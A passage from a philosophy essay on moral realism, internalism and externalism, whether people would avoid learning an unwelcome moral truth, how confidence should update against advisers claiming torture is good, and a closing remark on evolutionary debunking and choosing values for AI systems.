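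The second step relies on more than internalism, because a moral judgement might produce only a faint motivation. People have a reason to avoid learning the moral truth only if they expect the motivation to be strong enough to change what they do. They also have to avoid it without knowing exactly what it is, but a man can easily cross the road to avoid someone collecting for charity without knowing which charity it is. Armstrong's agent, which protects its goals because it wants to achieve them, would avoid moral truth for the same reason.

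Someone who wants to do what is right, *whatever that turns out to be*, has no such reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish this motivation from wanting to do particular things that one happens to believe are right, such as helping the poor. They think few people have much of the first kind. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer be able to justify putting your partner before a stranger. Most people would buy the present anyway. An adviser could try to explain the arguments, but you might understand them no better than a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would understand an explanation of online privacy.

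How much the dispute over internalism matters therefore depends on how far our starting values are from the correct ones:

| | If internalism is true | If externalism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Our values start near the truth | Learning the truth would change little, so people have little reason to avoid it, and even weak motivation may correct the remaining mistakes | People already do much of what is right for reasons of their own, but may knowingly keep their remaining mistakes |
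| Our values start far from the truth | Learning the truth would pull people towards things they now dislike or find repellent, so many may refuse to learn it | People could discover that they are badly wrong and carry on as before |

If our values start far from the moral truth, internalism offers a way for them to come to match it closely, but people would have to seek a truth they would rather not find. Bees would face the same choice, and a bee who suspected that the truth would stop her from serving the hive might think she had a duty not to learn it.

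Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a small group, perhaps even one person in a million, who found the correct view and cared about acting on it. These people could trade for what they want, just as a rich collector can acquire most of the surviving coins that show Julius Caesar because nobody else wants them nearly as much. The future might then largely match the correct values, even though most people's preferences never did.

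### If the truth were abhorrent

An alien morality might be horrifying, not just demanding. Suppose we learned that torturing babies was good in itself, and not merely as a way of preventing something worse. Tomasik's example of a command to eat babies raised the question of whether people would obey, but we can also ask whether they should.

Realists usually answer that we should do whatever is right, but that torturing babies could not be right. If someone claims that moral truth comes from stone tablets, and a forgotten line on one of them recommends torture, we should conclude that the tablets are not a source of moral truth. We are much surer that torture is wrong than we could be of any theory about where morality comes from. Many realists add that basic moral truths could not have been different, so torture could never have been good.

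But someone can still wonder whether she has made a mistake about what the truth is, just as she can wonder whether she has made a mistake in a proof. Some invented figures show how far her confidence should protect her. Suppose that she starts out 99.9% sure that torture is wrong, and that an adviser who is right about 99% of moral questions tells her that it is good. The chance that the adviser is correct is then

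(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

so she should still be about 91% sure that torture is wrong. If a second adviser, equally reliable and completely independent of the first, says the same, the chance that they are correct rises to about 91%. A realist who treats her moral beliefs as beliefs about independent facts has to allow that some amount of evidence would change her mind, unless she is absolutely certain of them. The coincidence argument also makes it harder to justify starting at 99.9%.

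Suppose the evidence that torture is good became overwhelming. An externalist could accept this and still consistently refuse to take part, though she would have to call her refusal wrong. An internalist who fully grasped the truth would have some motivation to torture. Before she grasped it, she might fear this change as she would fear a drug that made her enjoy cruelty. A realist will reply that a drug bypasses her reason and moral insight doesn't. The difference is important, but she couldn't detect it from the results alone, because either way she would sincerely approve of torture. The best she could do is follow the argument one step at a time and check that each step still seems good to her. People who change their minds about favouring their own children can do this too, and most of us don't think their change of mind is like the effect of a drug.

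Shamik Dasgupta (2017), in *Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority*, raises a different doubt. Suppose the non-naturalists are right that some acts have a special property that we can't reduce to anything about pleasure, needs or desires. Dasgupta asks why we should care which acts have it. Calling the property "rightness" doesn't explain why it should have any authority over what we do. If torturing a baby had this property, it would be hard to see why the property should matter to us more than the baby does.

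A non-naturalist can answer that if an act is right, we ought to do it, and that it makes no sense to ask why we ought to do what we ought to do. This works if our word "ought" already refers to the property she has in mind. But the bees may have a word that guides their lives just as "ought" guides ours and refers to a different property, and they could give the same answer. Even if anyone who grasped her property would be moved by it, that wouldn't show that it has authority, since a drug can also move us and has none. Naturalists can answer more easily. If pain is bad because of what it is like to suffer it, we can see why its badness should matter to us, though it is less clear why it should matter to a creature that has never felt pain.

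People who build artificial minds may have to choose values for them before anyone has settled these questions. Michael Dale and Bradford Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2022), argue that debunking arguments make it harder even to say what the builders should aim for. If evolution has given us mistaken values, an AI system that learns its values from human choices will probably learn the mistakes too. But the builders can't just remove the suspect values, because philosophers disagree about which values the debunking arguments undermine. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which several sets of values would share influence over what the system does. This should limit the harm from a mistake in any one set, but it would protect less against mistakes common to all of them, such as those that evolution gave every human.
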